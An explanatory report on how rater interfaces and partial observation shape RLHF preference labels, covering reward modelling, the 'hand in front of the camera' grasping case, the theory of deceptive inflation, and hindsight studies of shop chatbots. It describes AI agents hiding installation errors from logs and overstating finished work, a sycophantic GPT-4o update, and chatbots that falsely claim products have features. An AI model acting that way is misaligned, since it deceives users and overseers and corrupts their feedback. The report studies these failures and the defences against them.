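# What preference labels measure: how rater displays and interfaces shape human feedback for AI training

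## What does a preference label record?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare pairs of the system's outputs, such as two answers to one question or two short videos of a simulated robot, and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score new outputs. They then train the system to produce outputs that score well. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the systems whose developers have used RLHF or a variant of it.

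A preference label is the record of one such choice, and a rater is the person who makes it. Developers ask for choices because people find choosing easier than writing answers or giving absolute scores. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Christiano and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that scaled the method up to modern neural networks, that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

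### One label from start to finish

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected labels for an early chat assistant. In one example from the instructions to raters, a user who has a cat has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. Suppose the assistant produces two responses. Response A is a link to a website that supposedly has great advice on dogs and cats. Response B recommends introducing the animals slowly, giving each a safe space, and seeing a vet if serious problems come up.

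The rating tool (the software, instructions and question a rater works with) displays the conversation with the two responses under it. The rater reads them and forms a belief about which would help more. Perhaps the link in A looks like something a knowledgeable friend would send, so the rater clicks A. But the link probably leads nowhere, because this assistant had no internet access and often made up websites. The rater could have checked by trying it but did not.

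The training data includes only the conversation, the text of both responses and a mark beside A. Christiano and colleagues stored a similar record for their robot videos, made up of the two clips and the rater's choice. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out pairs for which the rater answered "can't tell". A row like this has no field for the rater's reason or the dead link.

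Next the developers train the reward model on many thousands of rows. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two responses, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

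With equal scores the chance is 50%. With a lead of 1 point it is 73%, and with a lead of 3 points 95%.

Suppose the reward model, before training on the row about the dog and the cat, scores the careful advice at 2 and the link at 1. The predicted chance of a click on the link is then 27%. The rater clicked the link. The training procedure computes a penalty, minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual choice, which here comes to about 1.31. It then adjusts the model so that the penalty falls, and the only way to do that is to narrow the gap and eventually reverse it. If the two scores met, the penalty would be 0.69. One row changes little. If links win in thousands of rows, though, the reward model will end up scoring links highly, and developers who train an assistant against those scores will get an assistant that offers more links. (The technical name for the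 assistant, seen as a rule for choosing what to write, is the policy.)

The score predicts which response raters will click, not which response is better. Bai and colleagues checked their scores against the logistic curve and found that reward models trained only on helpfulness labels followed it closely, meaning that raters preferred the higher-scoring response about as often as the formula predicts. But a reward model could predict every click correctly and still score the dead link above the advice, if raters prefer the dead link.

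The clicks are also noisy. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of any choice at 95%. This allowance handles random slips but not a mistake that most raters make because of how the screen is designed. Collecting more labels only makes that kind of mistake look better established.

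### What common rating screens show

Lambert calls the design of these screens "more of an art than a science" because the effect of small changes on users is not well studied. Commonly used screens differ a good deal.

Anthropic's 2022 tool looked like a chat window. At each of the assistant's turns, the rater saw two responses and a row of eight buttons, running from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. As Lambert notes, an even number of buttons rules out a tie, but raters could still signal a near-tie. Bai and colleagues asked them to click near the middle when two responses were equally helpful or unhelpful, especially if both had serious problems, and then left comparisons with the weakest preference out of the dataset. The dataset treated all the remaining preferences as equally strong, so a rater who found A somewhat better and one who found B dreadful produced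 identical rows. A few rows came from edits instead of comparisons. Late in the project, some raters could edit a response, and the researchers stored the edited version as preferred to the original, assuming that editing had improved it.

The meaning of a click also depended on the question. In the helpfulness task, raters chose the more helpful and honest response. In a second task, they tried to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. A click on A could therefore mean that A was better or that it was worse, and anyone who trains on the data has to know which. The chosen response also became part of the conversation, so each click determined what the next screen showed.

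The screen showed raters nothing outside the chat. In their longer instructions, Bai and colleagues warned raters that the assistant often fabricated websites and asked them to view any link with great suspicion, but they did not expect much fact-checking. A dead link is probably one of the easiest falsehoods to expose, yet they report that raters often preferred responses with links that did not work, so the choice of response A in the example above was ordinary.

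On Arena, a public website formerly named Chatbot Arena, users are the raters. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. A visitor types any prompt, two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to get so many different people to grade by one standard. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users. The basic procedure is still the same in November 2026, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Arena uses the votes mainly for a public ranking, which is also based on the Bradley-Terry model, but it says in *How It Works* that it shares some of the feedback with model developers.

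Arena voters ask their own questions, so they have an advantage over paid raters in knowing what a useful answer would be for. But they can vote without running the code or trying the advice. The public log that the site's operators released in August 2024 has fields for the two models, the vote, the time, the language of the prompt, the length of the texts and several tags for the type of prompt, but none for whether the answer worked.

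The "both are bad" button records something that a plain choice between two answers can't, because a choice only ranks them. Lambert observes that every answer on the screen may be wrong and one will still be chosen. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same limit. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the predicted choice, so no particular score means that an answer is good.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models whose versions stayed fixed throughout. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and, for the same pair of models, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Chen and colleagues conclude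 that voters became harder to please as better models appeared. The log contains no prompt text, so they could control for harder questions only through tags and similar measures. But the rise also appears within the same voter on the same pair, which makes a change in who was voting an unlikely explanation. Comparisons therefore kept their meaning while the standard for "good enough" shifted. However, a comparison doesn't record whether either response was good enough.

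In a product, the user often sees a single response with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon. A thumb is not strictly a preference label, because the user compares the response with what they expected rather than with a second response. Developers still train on thumbs. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that used thumbs from users as an additional reward signal. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the shift to several changes acting together, and says that user feedback, which can favour agreeable responses, probably amplified it. That was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs. Users can also rate a response after seeing little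 of what the model did. Lang and colleagues point out that when ChatGPT reads web pages to write an answer, users rate the answer without seeing the pages.

### The hand in front of the camera

All of these tools collect judgments of a display, which is everything the rater could see when giving the label. The display is distinct from the outcome, which is what the response or action led to, such as whether the code ran or whether the cat and the dog got on. The robot experiments of 2017 provide an early case in which the display did not match the outcome.

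Raters in those experiments watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose. Christiano and colleagues openly acknowledged the limits of this view, telling raters to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". The standard versions of their robot tasks penalize large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. They removed this penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. In a pendulum-balancing task, they asked raters to prefer a clip showing an upright pendulum to one in which the pendulum was out of sight, regardless of what it might be doing.

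This worked well when the clip showed what mattered, as it largely does for a backflip. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a rater less than an hour. The result was more elegant than the one its developers got from a reward formula they had spent two hours writing.

OpenAI's own account of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot trained to grasp objects. After training, it held its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. A flat image contains little information about depth, so a hand hovering in front of an object can look much like a hand holding it. Raters who preferred clips that looked like a grasp rated both equally, so their labels gave the reward model no basis for telling them apart. Hovering is presumably easier to learn, so the behavior can be explained without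 supposing any intention to deceive.

The labels accurately described what the picture showed, but that differed from what had happened. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for raters to judge depth. The account has no figures on how many labels were wrong or how much the lines helped, so it shows that this kind of failure can happen but not how often.

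Still, the case suggests that, in general, a preference label is evidence about the display first, and about the outcome only through what the rater infers from the display. Lang and colleagues formalize the second part of this claim in a model with an explicit term for the rater's beliefs about what happened. Labels can nonetheless be good evidence. With a short poem, the display is nearly all there is to judge, and an experienced programmer can often tell from ten lines of code whether they will run. The distinction between display and outcome would matter little if raters always inferred this well. It matters if changing only the screen, with the same events behind it, changes which item raters prefer, or if raters would take their labels back once they learned what happened, both of which researchers can measure.

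A preference label leaves more to infer when the system is an agent that works for hundreds of steps and then reports back. Arena no longer uses side-by-side votes for agents. In its Agent Mode, users work with one agent at a time and can approve or disapprove of each turn, and Arena treats the last such click on a task as the task's outcome. A user who has opened the finished files knows more than one who has only read the agent's message, but Arena records the same click for both. Arena reports that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete when they could have flagged the gap. It describes this as rarer but more consequential than leaving a part unfinished. By November 2026, Arena was separately measuring how often users confirm that a task is done and how often agents claim to have completed tasks that they have not.

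## What does training reward when raters see only part of what happened?

Standard RLHF trains an agent to produce episodes that look good to raters. Those episodes are also good if the display contains everything that matters. But when the display leaves something out, an agent can sometimes score higher with an episode that looks better but is actually worse. Lang and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out what goes wrong in that case, and how far a developer who knows what raters believe can correct it.

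### From states to labels

The model divides an episode into states. A state is a complete description of one moment, including which programs the computer has and which commands have failed. Each state has a reward, a number for how good it is by the rater's own standards. The return of an episode, G, is the sum of its rewards, though a more general version of the model gives later rewards less weight. The agent sees every state in full and chooses its actions based on what it sees. The true value of a policy, J, is its average return.

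The rater sees only what an observation function assigns to each state, which might be a line in a log or nothing. Every episode therefore has a display, but several episodes can share the same one. From the display, the rater forms a belief about what happened, which the model represents as a probability for each possible episode. Someone reading a log that ends early might think it 50% likely that the agent stopped there and 50% likely that a later step failed silently. The probabilities only have to add up to one, so the model does not require raters to guess well.

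The rater then judges each display by its expected return V, which is the average return of the episodes that could have produced it, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. The probability that the rater prefers one display to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the difference in V multiplied by a positive number β. A larger β means the rater more consistently picks the display with the higher V.

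A developer who uses standard RLHF proceeds as if the rater had seen both episodes in full, so that V was simply G. With enough labels, the developer knows how often raters choose each display over each of the others and can turn the formula around. The natural logarithm of the odds, divided by β, is the gap between the two scores, but this is a gap in V. The reward model therefore ends up giving each episode the V of its display, plus a constant that is the same for all episodes and makes no difference to training. Lang and colleagues write this apparent return as G_obs. Training the agent on it maximises the apparent value of the policy:

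J_obs = the average of G_obs over the episodes that the policy produces

This is how good the agent's episodes look, on average, to someone with the rater's beliefs.

The same problem arises without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to the procedure described so far, adjusts the policy directly on the labels. Lang and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that a family of methods including DPO converges on a policy that maximises an implicit reward, the one that best fits the raters' choices. If raters chose between partial displays, the best-fitting return is again G_obs.

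### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can get an episode wrong in two directions, and the model measures each separately:

Overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

Underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

For any one episode, at least one of these is zero. Their averages over a policy's episodes measure how much raters overrate and underrate the policy's work. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two kinds of bad behaviour, both relative to a reference policy, here the truly best one.

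A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if raters overestimate it more than they overestimate the reference policy and its apparent value is also higher. "Deceptive" here means systematically causing false beliefs for some purpose other than truth, which doesn't require intent. The robot hand in front of the camera would qualify if hovering looked like success more often than real attempts at grasping did.

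A policy shows **overjustification** relative to a reference policy if raters underestimate its value less but its true value is lower. Informing raters better can be a fault when it takes time away from the work itself. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on next steps. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the advisor better informed but the project worse off.

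Their central theorem connects these definitions to training. It applies when each state always produces the same display. Suppose one policy is best by apparent value but not by true value, and another is best by true value but not by apparent value. Compared with the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For every episode, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, as one can check by going through the cases. Averaging over a policy's episodes gives

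average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. This difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the trained policy must have higher overestimation or lower underestimation. If overestimation is higher, the policy fits the definition of deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. If underestimation is lower, it fits the definition of overjustification, because it is also worse.

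This result follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is hard to dispute. But it applies only where training has already settled on a worse policy, and it does not show how often that happens or how much true value is lost. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality that limits the loss. Relative to the truly best policy, the trained policy must gain at least as much from raters' errors as it loses in true value, so small errors can cause only small losses. If raters never misjudge any policy's average return by more than half a point in either direction, standard RLHF can't lose more than one point of true value.

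The theorem also doesn't imply that raters overrate the agent they end up with. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the best option looks exactly like a disastrous one, so raters mark it down and training selects the second-best option. Raters underrate that option too, because it looks like a slightly worse one.

### An agent that hides its errors

The main worked example is an agent that installs software on a user's computer. It first installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The rater sees only the log. The agent can discard error messages by adding a short instruction to its command. A successful installation still appears in the log, but a failed one does not.

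Installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA another 10. A failure that appears in the log costs 5 points. A hidden failure costs 5 + r, where r is how much the rater minds the cover-up. Suppose the drivers are in place and the log contains nothing further. Either the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a return of 1 − 5 − r. If the rater gives the hidden failure a probability of h, the silent log has an apparent return of 1 − h(5 + r). An openly logged failure has a return of −4, and the rater judges it correctly. A hidden failure therefore looks better than an open one when

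1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or equivalently h < 5 / (5 + r)

Successes look the same either way, so this comparison decides which kind of attempt training favours. If r is 1, training makes hiding errors more likely than logging them unless raters are more than five sixths (83%) sure that a silent log conceals a failure. This threshold is lower if raters mind cover-ups more, and falls to 50% when r is 5.

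The table shows the values of the agent's three options in two settings, calculated from Lang and colleagues' formulas with r = 1. In the "likely" setting, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time and h is 50%. In the "unlikely" setting, it installs successfully 10% of the time and h is 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value, likely | Apparent value, likely | True value, unlikely | Apparent value, unlikely |
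|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When success is likely, the best policy is to try and to log any errors, but a policy that hides them looks one point better to raters. Hiding errors is deceptive inflation here because raters overestimate that policy by 1.5 points on average and don't overestimate the honest one.

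Making raters more suspicious solves the problem when the installation is likely to succeed, once their suspicion passes the threshold. When success is unlikely, it causes a different failure. The best policy is then to stop after the drivers, but a suspicious rater takes the silent log for a probable cover-up and values it at −4.4. So the agent learns to attempt an installation that fails nine times in ten, only because the logged failure shows that it hid nothing. This is overjustification, because the agent reduces average underestimation from 5.4 points to zero while giving the user a worse result.

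If the chance of success is above zero but below one third, standard RLHF does not reach the best policy, however suspicious the rater is of a silent log. An agent that hides errors produces either a visible success or the same log as an agent that stops, so hiding always looks better to the rater than stopping.

### An agent that logs too much

In a companion example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. This time the normal log records errors but not successes. The agent can switch on verbose logging, which prints a long report that the rater would rather not see. Installing Python earns 1 point, and installing NumPy earns another 5. A failed attempt loses 1 point, and the long report takes r points off a success.

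Let r be 1 again and the chance of success 50%. Trying with normal logging has a true value of 3, trying with verbose logging 2.5, and stopping after Python 1. But a log that ends after Python might mean that the agent succeeded without logging anything further, or that it made no attempt. If raters think there is only a 10% chance that it succeeded, normal logging has an apparent value of 0.75. Verbose logging still has an apparent value of 2.5, so the agent learns to give the user too much output in order to show that it did the work.

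If raters think a silent log has a 90% chance of meaning success, the agent that stops after Python has an apparent value of 5.5. It gets most of the credit for an installation it never tried. The policy with the highest apparent value changes when raters put that chance at 30%. Normal logging is the best policy, but it never has the highest apparent value, because it produces either the same silent log as stopping or a visible failure.

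This problem would be easy to fix. If a successful installation added one short line to the log, a log that showed nothing about the installation would have only one explanation, and the problem would disappear. OpenAI did something similar for the robot hand with its white lines. Both fixes change the display without changing the raters or the training method.

These incentives also apply to events that the agent did not cause. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an episode sometimes begins in a bad state by chance. Raters cannot always tell when this has happened, and training can favour an agent that gives up some reward to keep them unsure. If the rewards are reversed, so that the chance start is a good one, the agent gives up reward to make that start visible to raters.

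### What stays open when the developer knows the beliefs

The problem comes partly from the developer's false assumption that raters saw everything. If the developer drops that assumption and knows exactly what raters believe when they see each display, it can look for rewards that would produce the observed choices given those beliefs.

Lang and colleagues show that even this may not be enough to identify the true return function. The rater's choices determine V for every display, up to a constant. If a change to the returns averages to zero under the rater's belief for every display, it leaves V, and therefore every choice, unchanged. When some assignment of rewards to states could produce such a change, no number of labels can rule it out. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the ambiguity, written ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where the matrix **B** contains the rater's beliefs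 and the matrix **Γ** converts rewards for states into returns for episodes. The labels determine the true return function, up to a constant, exactly when this set contains only zero.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to suppress errors. If raters consider both possibilities equally likely, their choices determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 10 points. Each is actually worth 10, but the labels fit equally well if a success is worth 0 without error suppression and 20 with it. An agent trained on those values will suppress errors.

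The NumPy example leaves no ambiguity about the values, even though a silent log after Python could again mean two things. The developer can work out the value of stopping from other episodes, whose displays have only one explanation. The only remaining unknown is the value of a quiet success, which the developer can then work out from the raters' judgment of the silent log. In another example, two states look identical on screen, but the developer can still separate their rewards because the states tend to last for different lengths of time.

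Lang and colleagues tried the corrected method on both tasks with a simulated rater, setting r to 1. They fitted a reward for each state to the rater's exact choice probabilities over all 28 pairs of distinct episodes and then computed the best policy for those rewards. They repeated each run ten times and got the same policy every time.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's reading of a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF corrected for beliefs | Best policy |
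|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | hides errors | hides errors | logs errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | tries and logs errors | stops | stops |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | stops | normal logging | normal logging |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | verbose logging | normal logging | normal logging |

Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, while the corrected version found it in three. The theory explains both NumPy results and the failure on CUDA. It gives no reason to expect the success on CUDA, where the ambiguity remained, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

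Correcting for raters' beliefs can make things worse. Suppose two options look the same to raters and are equally good, and a third looks different and is better. Standard RLHF picks the third. A developer who corrects for beliefs may choose a reward function that fits the labels but ranks an inferior option highest. Lang and colleagues leave open how to choose among the reward functions that fit, and how to act cautiously when several remain.

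They also show that where there is no ambiguity, a developer who is slightly wrong about the raters' beliefs will be only slightly wrong about the returns. The guarantee covers only small errors, and how small depends on the task.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Lang and colleagues also varied r and the rater's beliefs over a range of values and checked where the policy learned by standard RLHF changed. The results matched the predicted threshold in every case in the CUDA task and all but four in the NumPy task. This confirms the algebra, but it isn't evidence about how people read logs, because a formula generated all the labels in these experiments. The tasks also have only a handful of states.

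The model assumes that raters compute an expected return and then choose by the logistic formula. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do neither, but they consider the assumption favorable to RLHF and expect results in practice to be at least as bad. They support this with an example in which raters cannot teach the agent to aim for the best result, however they choose. The agent can aim for a bad, a good or an excellent result, and raters cannot tell good from excellent. Aiming for excellent occasionally ends in bad, but rarely enough to be worth the risk. If the reward model scores the display shared by good and excellent above the bad one, the agent aims for good, because that never ends in bad. If it scores the shared display lower, the agent aims for bad.

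The identity behind the theorem also holds when displays are random, but the proof that standard RLHF maximises J_obs fails, because the developer then sees choice frequencies that mix several displays. Randomness can also be easier to correct than consistent omission. Suppose the screen mixes up two options, worth −1 and 2, a third of the time. A rater who knows this, and who thought both equally likely beforehand, values the two displays at 0 and 1. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 1, but a developer who knows the error rate can recover the original. If two options always look identical, the developer can't recover the gap unless other episodes help to separate them.

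The one exception to this result is a rater who knows the agent's exact policy, understands how the environment works and reasons perfectly. For that rater, the policy's apparent value equals its true value. A rater who knew that the agent always hides its errors would treat every silent log as a failure and would correctly value the hiding policy at 3 in the "likely" CUDA setting. Such a rater could even judge a policy from a blank screen by estimating its average return directly.

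Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and the order of training makes it even less realistic. Raters often judge the work of an earlier version of the agent. If that version never hid errors, a sensible rater will have learned that silence doesn't indicate a hidden error, and hiding errors is rewarded most when raters believe this. So labels from a rater whose beliefs are accurate at the time can still steer training towards a policy that makes those beliefs inaccurate.

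The model also assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions, which probably makes it understate the problem for current agents. Lang and colleagues therefore exclude agents that report on their own work, such as a system that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that the money is growing. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses a framework without this restriction, in which a person and an AI assistant act together and the assistant's actions can affect what the person observes.

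### Modelling what raters believe

To correct for raters' beliefs, a developer has to write them down, but no rater has a probability for every episode that could have produced a log of several thousand lines. Lang and colleagues suggested that people think in terms of a few features that matter to them. Lang and Forré (2025) build a theory on this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*.

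In their model, every episode has certain features to certain degrees, the rater gives each feature a weight, and the return is the weighted sum. The rater's score for a display uses the same weights, but applies them to the features the rater believes are there. If the developer knows what the rater believed, they can find the weights by solving linear equations. In one example, a child named Alice scores four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her four scores are enough to work out that she gives these features weights of −2, 2, 1 and −1.

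In a second example, a rater scores four blocks of computer code, where the features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability, but the rater misses it. Because the rater believes all four blocks are free of vulnerabilities, the scores contain no information about how much the rater minds them, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the feedback perfectly.

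Lang and Forré resolve the ambiguity by adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the rater notices. The equations then have a single solution, even though the rater is still wrong about the earlier block. This works only if the developer knows about that mistake. Otherwise two blocks with identical features would have different scores, and no set of weights could produce both scores. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible episode can be obtained by adding and scaling the features that raters believe they see in the displays.

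Developers will not know the raters' features exactly either. Lang and Forré prove that developers don't need to if their belief model is rich enough to reproduce every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. If this richer model leaves no ambiguity, it leads to the correct return function. Lang and Forré propose building one from the internal representations of large AI models, since researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to linear patterns in them. They did not test the proposal, and a richer model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

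Li and colleagues doubt that belief models that developers specify by hand will carry over to agents that work in free-form language. They propose having another AI model read the complete record. This monitor is rewarded for exposing deception, a fixed verifier checks its accusations against the record, and the agent is penalized for each accusation the verifier confirms. They prove that if the verifier is perfect and the penalties exceed anything the agent could gain from raters' errors, the only stable result is an honest agent and an accurate monitor. An imperfect verifier also works if its errors are small enough and the penalties still outweigh the gains.

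They trained small language models, with four to eight billion parameters, on role-playing, search and online shopping tasks. Compared with the strongest alternative on each task, their method did 26.0% better at reducing deception in role-playing, and it raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3% in search and 39.8% in shopping. The belief-modelling approach still lacks this kind of evidence from working language models. But their method does not address what partial labels can reveal, because it needs a monitor with access to everything the rater missed.

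In all of this work, the person giving feedback lacks information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which the learning system cannot observe part of the situation, such as the user's goals and beliefs, and has to estimate it with an imperfect model. The paper derives a bound on the error in the learned reward. Part of the bound shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but another part comes from the imperfect model, and more comparisons alone do not remove it.

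Lang and colleagues' model is also limited in time, because everything that counts towards the return happens within the episode. A rater who saw the whole episode would therefore have nothing left to guess. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on giving raters simulated hindsight, addresses the separate problem that people may mispredict an interaction's consequences. For example, a customer can read all of a shop assistant's advice and still learn only after the purchase whether it was good.

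## How far do ratings given on the spot differ from judgments made once the outcome is known?

In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton University tested how much knowing the outcome changes people's ratings. They asked each person to rate a conversation with a shop's chatbot twice, once when it ended and again after the person learned how the purchase turned out. They also trained chatbots on each kind of feedback and compared the results.

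### A shop with hidden product features

Liang and colleagues simulated a shop that sells ten kinds of product, including televisions, laptops and refrigerators. In each conversation, a customer considers three options, each with a price and eight features, any of which may be present, missing or unspecified. The chatbot has the full list, but the customer sees none of the features, and in some versions no prices, so has to ask. The customer also has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may want to pay as little as possible.

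The study's measure of the outcome, true utility, depends only on the requirement and the purchase:

- A customer who buys nothing gets 0.
- A customer whose purchase fails the requirement gets −1.
- A customer whose purchase meets it gets the lowest price among the suitable options, divided by the price paid.

In one conversation, a customer could choose from three televisions. A cost $1,860 and C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. B cost $1,010, and its listing gave no resolution. Buying C was worth 1, buying A was worth 0.77, and leaving without buying was worth 0. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

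A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, not people, made the 10,000 training comparisons for each task, playing both the customer and the judge. For immediate feedback, it read conversations with two shops and picked the more satisfactory service. For hindsight feedback, the simulated customer decided what to buy and learned whether the purchase met the requirement before the judge chose between the shops.

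As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. One small chatbot, trained against a reward model with PPO, a standard algorithm, finished with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but a true utility of −0.71, which means its simulated customers would have done better to buy nothing. The same chatbot trained with hindsight finished with a rating of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. Training on immediate feedback with DPO reduced true utility less, to −0.51. Versions of the task with restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern.

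Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten of the shopping scenarios, assigning ten people to each of two chatbots in every scenario. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

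| Chatbot trained on | Rating on the spot | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' ratings differed by 0.05 points on the spot and by more than a point, in the other direction, once the outcome was known. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 probably understates how much buyers changed their minds, because it includes people who bought nothing and so had learned nothing new by the second rating.

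Ratings of the chatbot trained with hindsight hardly changed once raters knew the outcome, and its on-the-spot ratings correlated with true utility. The other chatbot's on-the-spot ratings had no significant correlation with it. So the labels were informative for one chatbot and nearly uninformative for the other, even though the shop and the rating question were the same. A developer who finds that on-the-spot ratings agree with outcomes before training can't assume that they will still agree afterwards.

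The human study has limits. Participants spent none of their own money, the experimenters chose their requirements, and the "outcome" was a piece of text that arrived within minutes. A more serious concern is that the chatbots were trained on an AI judge's preferences, so the study does not show what training on people's own preferences would have produced. Liang and colleagues checked the judge on ten scenarios with 30 people each. The majority preferred the same shop as the judge in all ten, and the judge's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. That is reassuring, but ten scenarios are few, and a majority vote does not show how much the 30 people disagreed.

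### Why a flawed forecast can still help

A developer usually can't wait until real customers have used what they bought. It seems odd, though, that a simulated outcome could replace the real one, since the simulator may be wrong.

The explanation lies in where the errors come from. A rating on the spot contains a forecast of how things will turn out, and the chatbot's words shape that forecast. Liang and colleagues write the two kinds of feedback as the same expected utility under different beliefs:

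foresight value = expected utility, given what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given what the simulator believes about the world

If the simulator's prompt leaves out the conversation, the chatbot's statements can't change the simulator's assessment of the television. The chatbot can still raise its score by changing what the customer buys, which is the kind of influence a developer wants to reward.

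Suppose the simulator gets the resolution wrong one time in five, at random. A television with 8K resolution then passes 80% of the time, and one without it passes 20% of the time. The gap is 60 points instead of the 100 a perfect simulator would give, so learning is slower, but the better television still scores higher on average. A convincing lie about the worse one eliminates the gap in ratings given on the spot, but not in ratings based on the simulated outcome.

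Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own model, which has 7 billion parameters and predicts outcomes less accurately. After PPO training, the chatbot still reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large simulator and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

The argument applies only to simulator errors that are unrelated to what the chatbot recommends. A simulator that consistently overrated cheap televisions would teach the chatbot to recommend them, even without any lying. Hindsight can also leave out information, as a log or a video clip can. In one failure case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. A simulated outcome would have confirmed that the racks adjust, but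 would not have shown that the customer could have saved $180. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, and they also tested an "oracle" version that reveals everything about all the options.

There is a time limit as well. If raters see what happens for N steps after the conversation, and each later step counts for γ times the one before, the difference in value between two chatbots can be off by at most

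γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps of hindsight and about 0.05 after 50. This holds for consequences that raters actually observe. The bound offers little reassurance when the important consequence comes late and counts as much as the early ones.

### Raters who could have checked

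The shop's customers could not look up a feature themselves. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters the evidence but little time to use it.

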